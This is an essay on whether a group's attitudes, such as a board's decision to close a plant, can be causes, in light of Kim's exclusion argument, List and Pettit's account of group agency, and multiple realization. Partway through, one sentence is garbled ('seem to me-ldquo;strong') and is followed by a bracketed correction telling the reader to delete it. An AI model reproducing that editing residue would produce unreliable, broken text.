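# Causal exclusion and group attitudes: can a group's beliefs and decisions cause anything its members do not?

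## What a group attitude is and how it depends on the members

A group attitude is a belief, aim or decision that someone ascribes to a group as a whole. People say, for example, that a court rejects an argument, a company wants a larger share of a market, or a government intends to raise a tax. They often use group attitudes to explain events, both in ordinary talk and in social science, as when they say that a plant closed because the board decided to close it. But a board acts only through its members, so a complete list of what each member thought, said and did before the closure would seem to explain it fully without mentioning the board's decision. This is the problem of causal exclusion for groups. It came from the philosophy of mind, where Jaegwon Kim raised the same problem about mental states and the brain states that underlie them.

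For example, a board has five members, each votes yes or no on closing a plant, and the plant closes if at least three vote yes. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible voting profiles. Ten contain exactly three yes votes, five contain four, and one contains five, so 16 of the 32 amount to the same decision to close.

Member-level facts are the states, actions and interactions of the individual members. A group's attitudes *supervene* on those facts if the attitudes cannot differ unless the facts do. The board's decisions meet this condition, since two meetings with the same five votes under the same rule cannot end in different decisions. The reverse does not hold, because the decision would stand if one yes vote moved from the third member to the fourth. The exact list of votes that makes up the decision on one occasion is its *realizer*, and *multiple realization* means that different realizers (here,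 16 of them) can make up the same decision. O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, explains the idea with dots on a page that form a shape. The dots determine the shape, but a partly or even entirely different set of dots could have formed it, so the shape is not identical with the dots that compose it.

The words "under the same rule" are needed because a board that required four votes to close the plant would keep it open on a three-to-two split. As List points out in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, members' attitudes settle a group's attitude only relative to some rule for combining them. So the rule either belongs among the facts on which the decision supervenes or has to stay fixed, as it does in the example.

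### Composition, identity and causation

Three claims about groups often travel together:

- Composition: a group consists of its members and their interactions, and of nothing else.
- Identity: each group attitude is the same property as some member-level property.
- Causation: group attitudes cause things.

Most philosophers in this debate accept composition, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose account of group agency most of the later work responds to, and their critics. Composition leaves the question of identity open. The decision to close the plant cannot be the same property as one particular list of votes, because 15 other lists would also have produced it. It might still be the same property as "at least three members vote yes", or as the disjunction of all 16 lists, but philosophers disagree about whether it is the same as either.

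If a group attitude is identical to a member-level property, it causes whatever that property causes, and the two do not compete as causes. If it is a distinct property, that alone does not show that it causes anything, so a further argument is needed. For example, the average age of a board supervenes on the members' ages, and countless combinations of ages would give the same average. Nobody would conclude from this that the average caused the board to close a plant.

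### When a group counts as an agent

List distinguishes three kinds of group attitude. An aggregate attitude is only a summary, which an observer computes from members' attitudes by some rule or statistic. An opinion poll reports an aggregate attitude, which may play no role within the population polled. A common attitude is one that every member holds, believes that every other member holds, believes that the others believe this, and so on. It can do more than an aggregate attitude, for instance by helping people coordinate a protest that none of them would start alone. Neither kind requires the group to be an agent. A corporate attitude does, because the group itself holds it and it governs what the group does. Corporate attitudes are therefore the obvious place to look for group-level causes. The board's vote fits this scheme a little awkwardly, since the board computes its decision just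 as a pollster would compute a majority opinion, but the vote is more than a poll because the company acts on the result.

To explain how a group could hold attitudes of its own, List and Pettit start with a general account of agents. In List's version, an intentional agent is a system with beliefs about its environment, goals for it, and a capacity to act on those goals in line with its beliefs. A state counts as a belief if its role in the system is to represent how things are, and as a desire if its role is to specify how things are to be. The definition doesn't require the system to be conscious or made of any particular material. A sufficiently sophisticated robot could meet it, and a thermostat trivially does.

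A group agent is then a collection of individuals organised so that, through the members' contributions, some of the group's states play these roles. In a company, the accepted accounts may represent the plant as loss-making, the strategy may set a profit target, and the managers may carry out the board's decisions. The group's behaviour must also be coherent enough for beliefs and desires to explain it. Isolated lapses are acceptable, as they are in people, but a stampede does not meet this condition at all. We presume that an individual human being is an agent, whereas, List says, anyone who claims that a group is one bears the burden of proof.

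This account depends on causation. On the ordinary reading, a state can guide a company's actions only if it helps cause them. So if the exclusion argument succeeded and group-level states caused nothing, that would cast doubt both on explanations that cite those states and on whether groups have beliefs and desires in the functional sense at all.

O'Madagain objects that a property can supervene on desires without being a desire, just as a pile of chairs is not a chair. He argues that groups have no consciousness of their own, and that it is hard to see what a desire would be in something with no feelings about the outcome. The usefulness of ascribing desires to groups does not show that groups have them, since people also attribute to the ghosts in Pac-Man a desire to kill him. He is right that supervenience cannot turn a sum of preferences into a preference. The functional definition is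 meant to explain what makes a group's state a desire, but it will satisfy only those who accept functionalism about desires. Even if the board's state is not strictly a decision, we can still ask whether it helps to close the plant.

### The discursive dilemma

The board's judgment on a single yes-or-no question follows directly from the members' judgments on that question, but this no longer holds when several questions are connected. Suppose the board hands the matter to a committee of three, A, B and C, who agree that the plant should close if and only if demand for its product has gone (p) and the plant cannot be converted to make anything else (q).

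| | Demand has gone (p) | No conversion possible (q) | Close the plant (p and q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Taking a majority vote on each proposition therefore can't be relied on to give a group the beliefs of a rational agent.

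One solution is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. The committee then closes the plant, although two of its three members think it should stay open. If B and C instead rejected both premises, the members' judgments on closure would be the same (yes, no, no), but majorities would reject p and q, and the plant would stay open. The group's judgment on closure therefore cannot be a function of the members' judgments on closure.

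The difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, set out the four conditions in the impossibility theorem on which List and Pettit rely:

- Universal domain: the procedure accepts any combination of consistent and complete individual attitudes.
- Collective rationality: the group attitudes that come out are consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: every member's attitudes carry equal weight.
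- Systematicity: the group's attitude to each proposition depends only on the members' attitudes to that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure satisfies all four conditions for any nontrivial group facing logically connected questions. List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, as the premise-based committee did.

Supervenience still holds, but on a wider base. The whole table fixes the committee's verdict on closure, and a second committee with the same table and the same procedure would have to reach the same verdict. List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, call this dependence "setwise" as opposed to "proposition-wise", meaning that the group's judgment on one proposition is a function of the members' sets of judgments across many. List's later formulation also allows contributions that are not attitudes. The order of voting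 matters too. O'Madagain considers a group that votes on p, on "if p then q" and on q, with majorities for the first two and against the third. If the group takes the conditional before q, its earlier answers commit it to accepting q. If it votes on q before the conditional, it has accepted p and rejected q, so it must reject the conditional. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the base must include the order of voting as well as the votes.

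List explicitly compares corporate attitudes to mental states on a non-reductive view. Corporate attitudes supervene on members' attitudes and contributions without being reducible to them, roughly as mental states supervene on their neural realizers. This parallel lets Kim's argument carry over to groups.

### Do the aggregation results show that groups are irreducible?

Several critics accept the theorem but deny that it establishes irreducible group agents. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) argues that the results show at most that the group intentions we ascribe in practice cannot all be both rational and determined by a rule from members' attitudes. List and Pettit keep the rationality requirement and conclude that some group intentions are not determined by any such rule. Flanagan replies that this conclusion depends on an unstated and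 false premise, that we can identify a group's intention without using a rule. A person can report what she intends, but a group cannot speak for itself, and a spokesperson's report ultimately rests on some individual's opinion about the group. Observers therefore have to work from the members' votes and a rule for counting them. Flanagan keeps the rule and gives up the requirement that group intentions be fully rational. He notes that lawyers identify an appeal court's decision from the judges' votes on the outcome, even when the published reasons reveal majority beliefs that contradict it.

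The court example is a good one, but part of this dispute is about what "reducible" means. Flanagan counts a group intention as reducible if *any* rule derives it from the members' attitudes. The premise-based committee follows such a rule, so its verdict is reducible by his standard. List would call the same verdict holistic and not straightforwardly reducible, and both descriptions fit the table.

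Alexander and Morley dispute the inference from failed systematicity to irreducibility, using interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board or its predecessor. In 1995 the predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards or lose the endorsement of the international regulator of stock exchanges. It adopted an American standard on financial instruments almost word for word and, according to a former member, spent very little time on the technical content. The decision did not track what members thought of the standard's parts, so systematicity failed. Yet the members' fear for the organisation and their beliefs about what the regulator would approve fully explain the decision. The case shows that a failure of systematicity leaves the question of reducibility open, though a single organisation cannot show how common such cases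 are. Alexander and Morley grant that irreducible group agents are possible, but conclude that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that actual firms and states are examples.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) similarly objects that List and Pettit's core argument is invalid: the holistic dependence of group beliefs does not entail that facts about groups are not readily reducible. Moen (2021) adds that members vote strategically, and that treating the group as an agent hides this. In the committee, for example, B accepts p but opposes closure, and under the premise-based procedure B can keep the plant open by voting against p. Anyone who looked only at the committee's resulting "belief" that demand is holding up would miss why the committee has that belief.

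These objections seem to me-ldquo;strong against the claim that the theorem proves irreducibility, and they leave the causal question nearly untouched.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The section ends with the paragraph below.]

These objections are strong against an argument from the theorem to irreducible groups, but they hardly affect the causal question. The five-member board faces no discursive dilemma, and its decision is about as simple a function of the members' votes as a decision can be. The decision still has 16 realizers, so one can ask whether it closed the plant or only the particular votes did. As Alexander and Morley note, List and Pettit describe the autonomy they claim for groups as epistemological, not ontological, and a limit on what observers can track does not settle what causes what. The causal question arises if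 some group attitudes are candidates for causes, meaning that they are distinct from the particular realizers they have on a given occasion and that people cite them to explain what happened next.

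## The exclusion argument applied to groups

Kim directed his argument at nonreductive physicalism, the view that everything is physically constituted but mental properties are not identical with physical ones. List models his view of group attitudes on nonreductive physicalism, so if the argument defeats that view, it seems likely to defeat his as well. But Kim wrote his premises for minds and brains, and one of them is false when restated for boards and votes.

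### Kim's argument about minds

Jennie eats a peach because she wants one, to borrow an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*. Kim's argument that her desire cannot have moved her arm, unless the desire is itself something physical, uses five premises:

1. Distinctness: her desire is not the same property as any physical property.
2. Supervenience: whenever someone has a mental property, she has at that moment some physical property that guarantees it.
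3. Closure: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment.
5. No systematic overdetermination: the effects of mental causes are not generally like that man's death.

Suppose the desire did cause Jennie's arm to move. The movement is a physical event, so by closure it also has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state on which the desire supervenes. By distinctness, the desire and the brain state are two causes. By exclusion, the movement can have both only if it is overdetermined, and the last premise denies that it is. So one of them is not a cause. It must be the desire, because if we ruled out the brain state, closure would require another sufficient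 physical cause, and the same problem would arise again. Therefore, if the desire is not identical with something physical, it did not move her arm.

Closure in this sense leaves room for additional, non-physical causes. "Closure" sometimes means the stronger claim that physical events have *only* physical causes, but that claim assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove, and Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, rightly advises against starting from it. Exclusion has to cover partial causes as well as sufficient ones. Otherwise, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one could escape the argument by calling the desire an insufficient cause. On this strict reading, premises 4 and 5 together give the exclusion principle in the form that matters for groups: if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property supervening on it causes that effect.

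Kim also has a preliminary argument for cases where the effect is mental rather than physical, such as when Jennie's desire causes a plan to go to the shop. The plan supervenes on some later brain state, which is enough for the plan whatever happened earlier. Kim infers that the desire can cause the plan only by causing that brain state, so mental-to-mental causation always involves mental-to-physical causation. He compares the plan to the colour of a lump of bronze, whose microstructure now is enough to make it yellow now, whatever its colour a moment ago. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, objects that the microstructure determines the colour without causing it, so it's unclear why it should compete with an earlier cause. Kim eventually relied on his readers simply seeing the tension.

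This complaint is fair, but it does little to support the claim that group attitudes have effects. A board's decision usually matters because of what people then do, such as a manager dismissing workers, and a manager's action is not a group attitude. So anyone who thinks that boards cause things already accepts that group-level states affect individuals. Corry (2013) makes the same point about minds in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*: whatever is wrong with Kim's preliminary step, we want to be able to say that an intention to raise an arm made the arm go up.

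### The premises rewritten for a board

Suppose the first, second and fourth members of the board vote yes, the other two vote no, and the plant closes. The premises become:

1. Distinctness: the decision to close is not the same property as this list of votes, since 15 other lists would have amounted to the same decision.
2. Supervenience: under the majority rule, this list of votes guarantees the decision to close.
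3. Closure: if an event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient cause among the member-level facts at that time.
4. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.
5. No systematic overdetermination: when a board closes a plant, the closure does not generally have two independent causes, each of which would have been enough.

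The conclusion would be that the list of votes closed the plant and the decision did not.

Distinctness is fairly hard to deny in this form, because it separates the decision only from one particular list of votes. Someone could still identify the decision with the property "at least three members vote yes" and argue that this property is the cause. Kim would object, since he does not count a disjunction of different kinds as a genuine kind. Supervenience is even harder to deny for the board than for the mind, because the connection Kim had in mind holds by the laws of nature, whereas three yes votes out of five make a majority by arithmetic.

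Closure is false when applied to a group's members. Physical closure does not imply that the facts about a board's five members are causally complete, because it concerns everything physical, and the members are a very small part of that. A flood can close a plant without a vote. Even when the board does decide, shutting the plant also depends on the articles of association that fix the voting rule, the minutes, the server that delivers the order, the manager who carries it out and the lock on the gate.

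The premise could be repaired by widening it to include the whole physical state of the company and its surroundings, but then the sufficient cause would no longer be anything the members did. The votes would compete with that state as a cause just as the decision does, so the argument would give no reason to credit the members instead of the board.

A better repair starts from a distinction Bennett draws between two kinds of sufficiency. In the strict sense, only a huge sum of events and background conditions suffices for anything, and neither the votes nor the decision would qualify. In the ordinary sense, a cause suffices *in the circumstances*, as striking a match suffices for a flame if there is oxygen. The buildings, documents, machines and weather can all go into the circumstances. The argument can then use a weaker premise:

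3*. (Local sufficiency) If a group attitude is causally sufficient for an effect in certain circumstances, its realizer is also causally sufficient for that effect in those circumstances.

Local sufficiency requires only that the votes suffice for the closure wherever the decision does. It does not require member-level facts to be causally complete, and it is compatible with floods and broken servers. Local sufficiency is enough for the argument, since the decision and the votes are then two sufficient causes of the closure.

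It is less clear whether supervenience alone establishes local sufficiency. If causal sufficiency just means being enough given the laws of nature and the circumstances, it does, because the votes are enough for the decision and the decision is enough for the closure, so the votes are enough for the closure. Corry argues that this reasoning fails if causation means anything stronger. Still, in the board's case we can check the premise directly by following events from the raised hands to the chair's count and the letter to the plant.

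The premise would also fail if organised groups had powers that no facts about their members and surroundings could account for. Corry finds the same difficulty in Kim's original premise. If closure means that every physical event has a cause traceable to the properties of the individual objects of fundamental physics, it simply denies the emergentist view that complex things can have causal powers of their own. So a defender of emergent social powers can reject local sufficiency without contradiction, but needs to give an example of such a power, and the five-member board doesn't seem to have one.

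### Levels and orders

A natural reply to the argument is that a board can do things that none of its members can do alone. Kim would agree but still deny that the board's decision causes anything beyond what its members' votes cause. His reason depends on a distinction between levels and orders, which *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block 2003) quotes and discusses at length.

In Kim's usage, a property's level depends on what kind of thing has it. Socrates's properties are at a higher level than those of his cells, which are at a higher level than those of his molecules. Orders distinguish properties of the same thing. A second-order property is the property of having some first-order property that meets a given condition. For example, a pill is dormitive, in one sense of the word, if it has some property that causes sleep. The pill's chemical composition is the first-order property that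 meets this condition. Being dormitive and having that composition are both properties of the pill, so they are at the same level although they differ in order.

Kim calls a property micro-based if it is the property of being made up entirely of non-overlapping parts that have certain properties and stand in certain relations to each other. Being a water molecule is an example, with two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom as the parts and their bonds as the relation. Kim accepts that micro-based properties bring new causal powers, in the sense that none of the parts has them. A second-order functional property brings no new causal powers. For example, a sleeping pill puts people to sleep because of its chemistry, and the fact that it has some chemistry or other that does so contributes nothing further.

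The exact list of votes is a micro-based property of the board. The board's parts are the five members, their properties are their votes, and the relation between them is sitting together under the majority rule. This property has a power that no member has, since no member can close the plant alone. So Kim's framework allows a board to cause things, which an individualist may think already concedes too much.

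The board's decision to close the plant is a second-order property, that of having some list of votes with at least three yeses. List and Pettit's functional account of group attitudes also suggests that the decision is second-order, since it defines a state by its role. By Kim's standards, the decision has only the causal powers of the list that realizes it on that occasion. The decision and the list compete as causes, and both are properties of the board, so evidence that organised groups can do more than their members separately has no bearing on that competition.

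Treating the decision as a single micro-based property with 16 different compositions would undermine Kim's reason for thinking such properties safe from the exclusion argument, which is that each one is *identical* with a configuration of parts. The decision is not identical with any one of its 16 lists. Block raises a similar question about jade, which can consist of either of two minerals. Kim's usual response was to split such a property into several, each with a single composition, which here would mean 16 kinds of decision to close the same plant.

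### Where the causal powers would go

Block objects that the exclusion principle cannot stop at the brain. Mental properties supervene on neurological ones, neurological properties on biochemical ones, and so on down. If each property loses its causal powers to the one beneath it, all of them drain to the lowest level of physics. Physicists have not settled whether there is a lowest level, and if there isn't, nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that his client owes no damages because it is therefore unsettled whether cancer ever causes death. He concludes that we should reject the exclusion principle. Kim had already replied, in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), that micro-based properties stop the drain. If being water is the same property as being H₂O, the two cannot compete, and water keeps whatever powers H₂O has. Block answers that this works only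 where each higher-level property has a single composition. Rigidity has different compositions in diamond and glass, yet the same law of motion applies to rigid bodies of both kinds.

Block's objection matters for groups because people who use the exclusion principle to deny the board causal powers generally want to leave those powers with the members. But a member's vote also has many possible realizers. She can raise either hand or press a button, and many different patterns of neural activity could lie behind the same choice. Unless her voting yes is identical with some physical configuration, the principle rules out her vote as a cause by the same reasoning that ruled out the board's decision. An individualist who wants to grant causal powers to the members but not to the board therefore needs some other reason for treating them differently.

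### Is the board like two assassins?

Nobody thinks that a board and its members overdetermine a plant closure the way two assassins who shoot the same man overdetermine his death. The more doubtful premise is the exclusion principle itself, which implies that two sufficient causes always amount to overdetermination. Kim called the principle "virtually an analytic truth", but Árnadóttir and Crane have a simple counterexample, which Morris (2023) repeats in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* If a hammer rests with its head on soft clay, both the head and the hammer cause a dent. The head and the hammer are distinct things, but they do not overdetermine the dent in the way the assassins overdetermine the death.

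Bennett offers a test that explains the difference. Two causes, m and p, overdetermine an effect e only if both of these statements are true, and not merely because the situation they describe is impossible:

- If m had happened without p, e would still have happened.
- If p had happened without m, e would still have happened.

Both statements are true of the two assassins but false of two causes that are each needed, such as the match and the oxygen. If m and p are the same event, neither can happen without the other, so the statements are true only because anything follows from an impossibility.

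Martin Jones put a difficult case to Bennett. Billy and Suzy are a firing squad. Billy does not want to be the only killer, so he fires at the victim only once he sees that Suzy has fired, and otherwise fires into the air. Two bullets hit the victim at once, but if Billy had fired without Suzy, the victim would have lived. One of Bennett's answers is that the relevant cause is Billy's firing *at the victim*, and if he had done that without Suzy, the victim would still have died.

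For the board, let m be the decision to close and p the exact list of votes, three to two. If the board had reached the decision without that list, some other list would have had at least three yes votes and the plant would still have closed, so the first statement is true. If we hold the voting rule fixed, the condition in the second statement is impossible, because that list *is* a majority for closure. If we let the circumstances vary, the members could have voted the same way without deciding anything, for instance in a straw poll before the meeting opened. The plant would then have stayed open, so the second statement is false. Either way, the decision and the votes fail the test for overdetermination.

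Bennett reaches the same conclusion about pain. Certain nerve fibres could fire in a laboratory dish without any pain, but then they would not make anyone pull a hand back from a stove.

She adds that only someone who thinks the complete lower-level facts guarantee the higher-level facts can use this defence. A dualist thinks that a separate law of nature connects the brain to the mind. That law could conceivably fail once while everything physical stayed the same, and the hand would still move, so on the dualist's view the movement is overdetermined. Likewise, the exclusion argument would apply in full to anyone who believed in a group mind over and above the members, tied to them by some contingent law, but not to philosophers who accept that a group consists of nothing but its members and their interactions.

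Bennett acknowledges that the defence shows only that two things would not compete as causes, not that both are causes. For example, the average age of the board could not have been different while the members' ages stayed the same, so it would not overdetermine anything alongside them, but it still did not close the plant. The defence also does not give the decision any causal power independent of the members. Bennett thinks that physicalists have to do without such independent powers in any case.

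Morris accepts that exclusion is not a conceptual truth and that mental causes don't resemble assassins, but still thinks that believing in higher-level causes multiplies causes without need. Each assassin's shot has some effects of its own, such as a separate noise, but every effect of a higher-level cause also has a sufficient lower-level cause. On this view, the board's decision is superfluous for every effect it has.

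This is probably the most defensible version of the exclusion argument, and Morris presents it modestly, as the terms on which the debate should take place. It is not decisive against the board. Someone who already accepts that the votes and the rule exist posits nothing further by accepting that the decision exists. An account that names one cause of closure is also simpler, in one respect, than one that names 16 different causes. Which kind of simplicity should count depends on what we want to use causal claims for.

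### Causation as production

Kim's confidence in exclusion is easier to understand given that, as he acknowledged, he thought of causation as *production*, in which one thing generates another, usually by some continuous process or transfer of energy. Philosophers distinguish this from *dependence*, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. If the votes have already generated the closure, the decision seems to have nothing left to generate. Block points out that this treats causal work as a fixed quantity, so that two sufficient causes would do 200 per cent of it. He argues that we cannot add up the work in this way if there are causal laws at several levels.

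Dependence does not support exclusion in this way. The flame depends on both the match and the oxygen, and neither excludes the other. Corry shows that sufficiency under the laws of nature does not support exclusion either. A certain magnetic field splits a beam of particles in two if the particles have a property called spin ½. Electrons and positrons are the only particles with a rest mass of 0.511 million electron volts, and they all have spin ½. So that mass and that spin are each sufficient for the beam to split, but nobody would call the splitting overdetermined. List and Menzies argue that the exclusion principle can fail even for causes that are both sufficient for their effects and necessary for them in the relevant circumstances, so it needs revision.

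Corry draws a dilemma from this. Supervenience alone shows that the votes cause the closure only if causation is understood weakly, for example as sufficiency. But the conclusion that the decision does not cause the closure depends on exclusion, which is true only if causation is understood more strongly, for example as production. Even if the decision produces the closure and supervenes on the votes, it does not follow that the votes produce the closure, because production doesn't pass along a chain that includes supervenience. A defender of Kim's argument therefore has to show separately that the votes produce the closure.

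Bennett notes that causation by omission does not exist on the production view. Neither does causation by double prevention, in which a cause removes something that would have prevented the effect. Yet boards close plants largely in these ways. They withdraw money that would have kept the plant open, and then nobody orders materials or starts the machines. The members' votes may produce a letter to the bank, but on a strict production view they do not produce the closure. So the notion of causation that best supports the exclusion argument may imply that neither the board nor its members caused the closure.

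Bennett nevertheless denies that the exclusion problem depends on production. People who think of causation as dependence also believe that firing squads sometimes overdetermine a death, so they too must explain why a mind and its brain differ from the members of a firing squad, and they can do this only by looking at how the mind and brain are related. She is right that this needs explaining, but without production there is little reason to assume that a sufficient cause excludes others, which is why Kim's case rests on production.

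### Do people find exclusion intuitive?

Kim also claimed that the problem comes from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this claim in three experiments with Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used invented plants and rocks so that any dualist beliefs about the mind would not affect participants' answers.

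In the main story, lizards that eat a plant called a yorgi develop "arteritis", a harmless condition with small tears in the arteries. In one version, all yorgis are made of heavy "alpha-molecules", which bump against the artery walls. In the other, some yorgis are made of pointed "beta-molecules", which damage the walls by a different mechanism, so being a yorgi has two realizers. A lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and develops arteritis. Participants had to say whether the plant caused the arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules. To find out who accepted supervenience, the researchers also asked whether a yorgi was "nothing more than" an assemblage of such molecules.

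In the first experiment, 68 participants had to choose one answer. Among the 52 who accepted supervenience, those who had read about a single kind of molecule clearly preferred the molecular answer, while those who had read about two kinds had no significant preference. This difference is the opposite of what Kim's view implies, since on his view multiple realization should count against the higher-level property. But because the choice was forced, the experiment didn't show whether participants thought the other answer was also true.

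In the second experiment, 322 participants could answer "both", and the question came in three wordings: whether the plant made the difference to the arteritis, caused it, or physically produced it. The third experiment, with 218 participants, gave arteritis two realizers of its own and asked separately what caused the arteritis and what caused the tiny holes that made it up in that case. The table shows the percentage giving each answer among participants who accepted supervenience and read the version with two kinds of molecule. The second experiment's figures also include responses to a story about buzzing rocks.

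| Effect | Wording | Only the molecules | Only the higher-level kind | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 2: arteritis or buzzing | Made the difference | 22.6 | 22.6 | 54.8 |
| | Caused | 10.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 |
| | Physically produced | 12.9 | 9.7 | 77.4 |
| Experiment 3: arteritis | Made the difference | 30.4 | 17.4 | 52.2 |
| | Caused | 16.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 |
| | Physically produced | 29.4 | 5.9 | 64.7 |
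| Experiment 3: tiny holes | Made the difference | 65.2 | 0.0 | 34.8 |
| | Caused | 64.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| | Physically produced | 70.6 | 5.9 | 23.5 |

Most people accepted both causes of the arteritis, and mentioning physical production did not make them significantly more likely to exclude the higher-level one. In the second experiment, adding a second realizer made people more likely to credit *only* the higher-level kind, as List and Menzies might hope, but only a minority gave this answer. The exception was the case of the tiny holes, where most people credited only the molecules, whereas at least 80 per cent had accepted both causes when there was a single kind of molecule.

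These results are good evidence against Kim's claim about how people ordinarily understand causation. They cannot show that higher-level properties really are causes, and Blanchard and colleagues accept that a philosopher could defend exclusion on other grounds, such as a well-supported theory of causation. It is also uncertain how far the results extend to boards. The stories involved no groups, gave each kind only two realizers, and spelled out the mechanisms. The researchers suspect that people may give realizers less causal credit when there are many of them, or when the mechanism is hard to specify, like the one linking interest rates to inflation.

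The answers about the tiny holes do suggest a way of thinking about the board. The board's minutes record that the third member voted no. The decision to close the plant cannot account for that entry, because the board could have reached the same decision with her support. Only the exact list of votes can. But the plant would have closed either way, so this reason for crediting only the list does not apply to the closure.

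## Multiple realization and the wild-disjunction argument

The plant would have closed under any of 16 lists of votes. Many philosophers of social science take facts like this to show that descriptions of individuals can never replace descriptions of groups. Jerry Fodor devised the argument for every science other than physics, and R. Keith Sawyer applied it to sociology in articles from 2001 onwards. The argument concerns whether one theory reduces to another, not whether group attitudes cause anything, but Sawyer hoped to answer both questions.

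### Fodor's argument against reduction

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, began with a strict account of reduction. Suppose economics contains a law that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations. To reduce it to physics, someone must find physical predicates P₁ and P₂ that make all three of these statements laws:

- Something is S₁ if and only if it is P₁.
- Something is S₂ if and only if it is P₂.
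- P₁ situations bring about P₂ situations.

The first two are *bridge laws*, which connect the vocabularies of the two sciences. Together with the third, they entail the economic law.

Fodor accepted that every particular economic event is a physical event, but denied that every *kind* of economic event therefore matches a physical kind. Gresham's law, for example, that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges. People have made these with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description that covered all of these events would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives with nothing physically significant in common. An immortal physicist might complete the list once history was over. Even then, the list would not give us a bridge law, because a law has to cover exchanges that could have happened as well as those that did.

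Fodor used "natural kind" to mean, roughly, a property that appears in the laws of some science, and he admitted that this makes the notion only as clear as that of a law. Being transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower is easy to define, but it isn't a natural kind because no science has a law about it. Fodor thought that a match between monetary exchange and some physical kind would be an enormous coincidence, but he didn't claim to have proved reduction impossible, and he thought the question was ultimately empirical.

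### Sawyer's nonreductive individualism

Sawyer moved the argument up a level, so that sociology takes the place of economics and facts about individuals take the place of physics. Cresswell (2021), in *Sawyer’s Theory of Social Causation*, sets out the resulting view, which Sawyer called nonreductive individualism. Its main claims are:

1. Only individuals exist, and every social event is identical with some event involving individuals.
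2. Social properties supervene on the properties of individuals.
3. Different arrangements of individuals can realize the same social property.
4. For many social properties, these arrangements are so heterogeneous that no scientific regularity connects the property with them.
5. Those social properties therefore do not reduce to properties of individuals.
6. Social properties nevertheless cause later social properties and constrain what individuals do.

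Sawyer's best-known example is the property of being a church, which different cultures and groups realize in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* lists it with Harold Kincaid's earlier examples of revolutions, bureaucracies and peer groups. Sawyer also discussed competitive team sports. He thought the fourth claim was probably true of social properties in general, but said that only research could show whether it held in a given case.

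The sixth claim raises the exclusion problem again. In Sawyer's diagram, the individuals' states at one time determine a social property at that time, and the same holds a moment later. The earlier social property causes both the later one and the individuals' later states. But the individuals' earlier states also cause their later states, so those later states have the two competing causes from which Kim's argument starts. According to Cresswell, Sawyer also held that a social property's causal power comes only from the individuals' present states and not from the property's history, and Kim could agree with most of that.

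### What makes a disjunction wild?

The realizers of a property form what Fodor calls a *wild disjunction*, relative to some lower-level vocabulary, if no single description in that vocabulary both picks out all and only the possible realizers and could figure in a law. We can only list the realizers, and the list has no natural end.

The number of realizers does not matter. The board's 16 lists of votes all fall under one short condition, "at least three members vote yes". A board of 101 members voting by simple majority could decide to close a plant in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. That is far too many to write out, but they all fall under "at least 51 members vote yes".

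The discursive dilemma doesn't produce a wild disjunction either. Each of the committee's three members judges two premises and so has four possible pairs of answers, which makes 4³ = 64 possible tables. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee closes the plant in 16 of them, and these share a simple condition, that at least two members accept the first premise and at least two accept the second.

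A church, by contrast, may have a priest, a bishop and a building, or it may consist of a few families who sit together in silence in a borrowed room. The phrase "worship together" could describe the members of both, but it covers nearly as great a variety of conduct as "church" does. Similarly, if a company has a hostile policy towards a rival, its sales managers might sell below cost, its lawyers might file weak lawsuits, or its executives might quietly recruit the rival's engineers without anyone writing the policy down. The list is open-ended, because somebody may later think of another method.

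The realizers in these examples are heterogeneous because people identify the property by its role. We decide whether new conduct is part of a hostile policy by asking what it is meant to do to the rival, and its resemblance to earlier conduct matters much less. But we find out whether the board has decided to close the plant by counting votes. So the argument is more promising for a group's standing aims and beliefs than for decisions made by applying a fixed rule to votes.

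Wildness also depends on which lower level we choose. "Vote yes" is a social description. Members can vote yes in many physical ways, and a raised hand at an auction means something else, so even a single yes vote may have a wild disjunction of realizers relative to bodily movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many individualists count rules and social roles as facts about individuals, whereas their opponents classify them as social, so the two sides often talk past each other. An individualist can easily reduce the board's decision to facts about members' votes, but not to facts about bodies and their movements alone. Allowing only those physical facts would also exclude most of what people ordinarily say about individuals.

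### Are real social properties wildly disjunctive?

The sociologist Margaret Archer called Sawyer's notion of wild disjunction "wildly inappropriate" to the material in her history of state education in England, Denmark, France and Russia from 1789 to 1975. The four countries built their systems in different ways, but she found that the kind of system that developed was systematically connected to the actions of governments, teachers and other groups.

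Her history is weaker evidence than that verdict suggests. As Cresswell notes, she dealt mainly with groups and treated individuals as their representatives. She also accepted that such systems originate in individuals' actions, but said we cannot know the causal chain. Finding regularities between one group's actions and another's doesn't establish whether anything equally regular holds among individuals.

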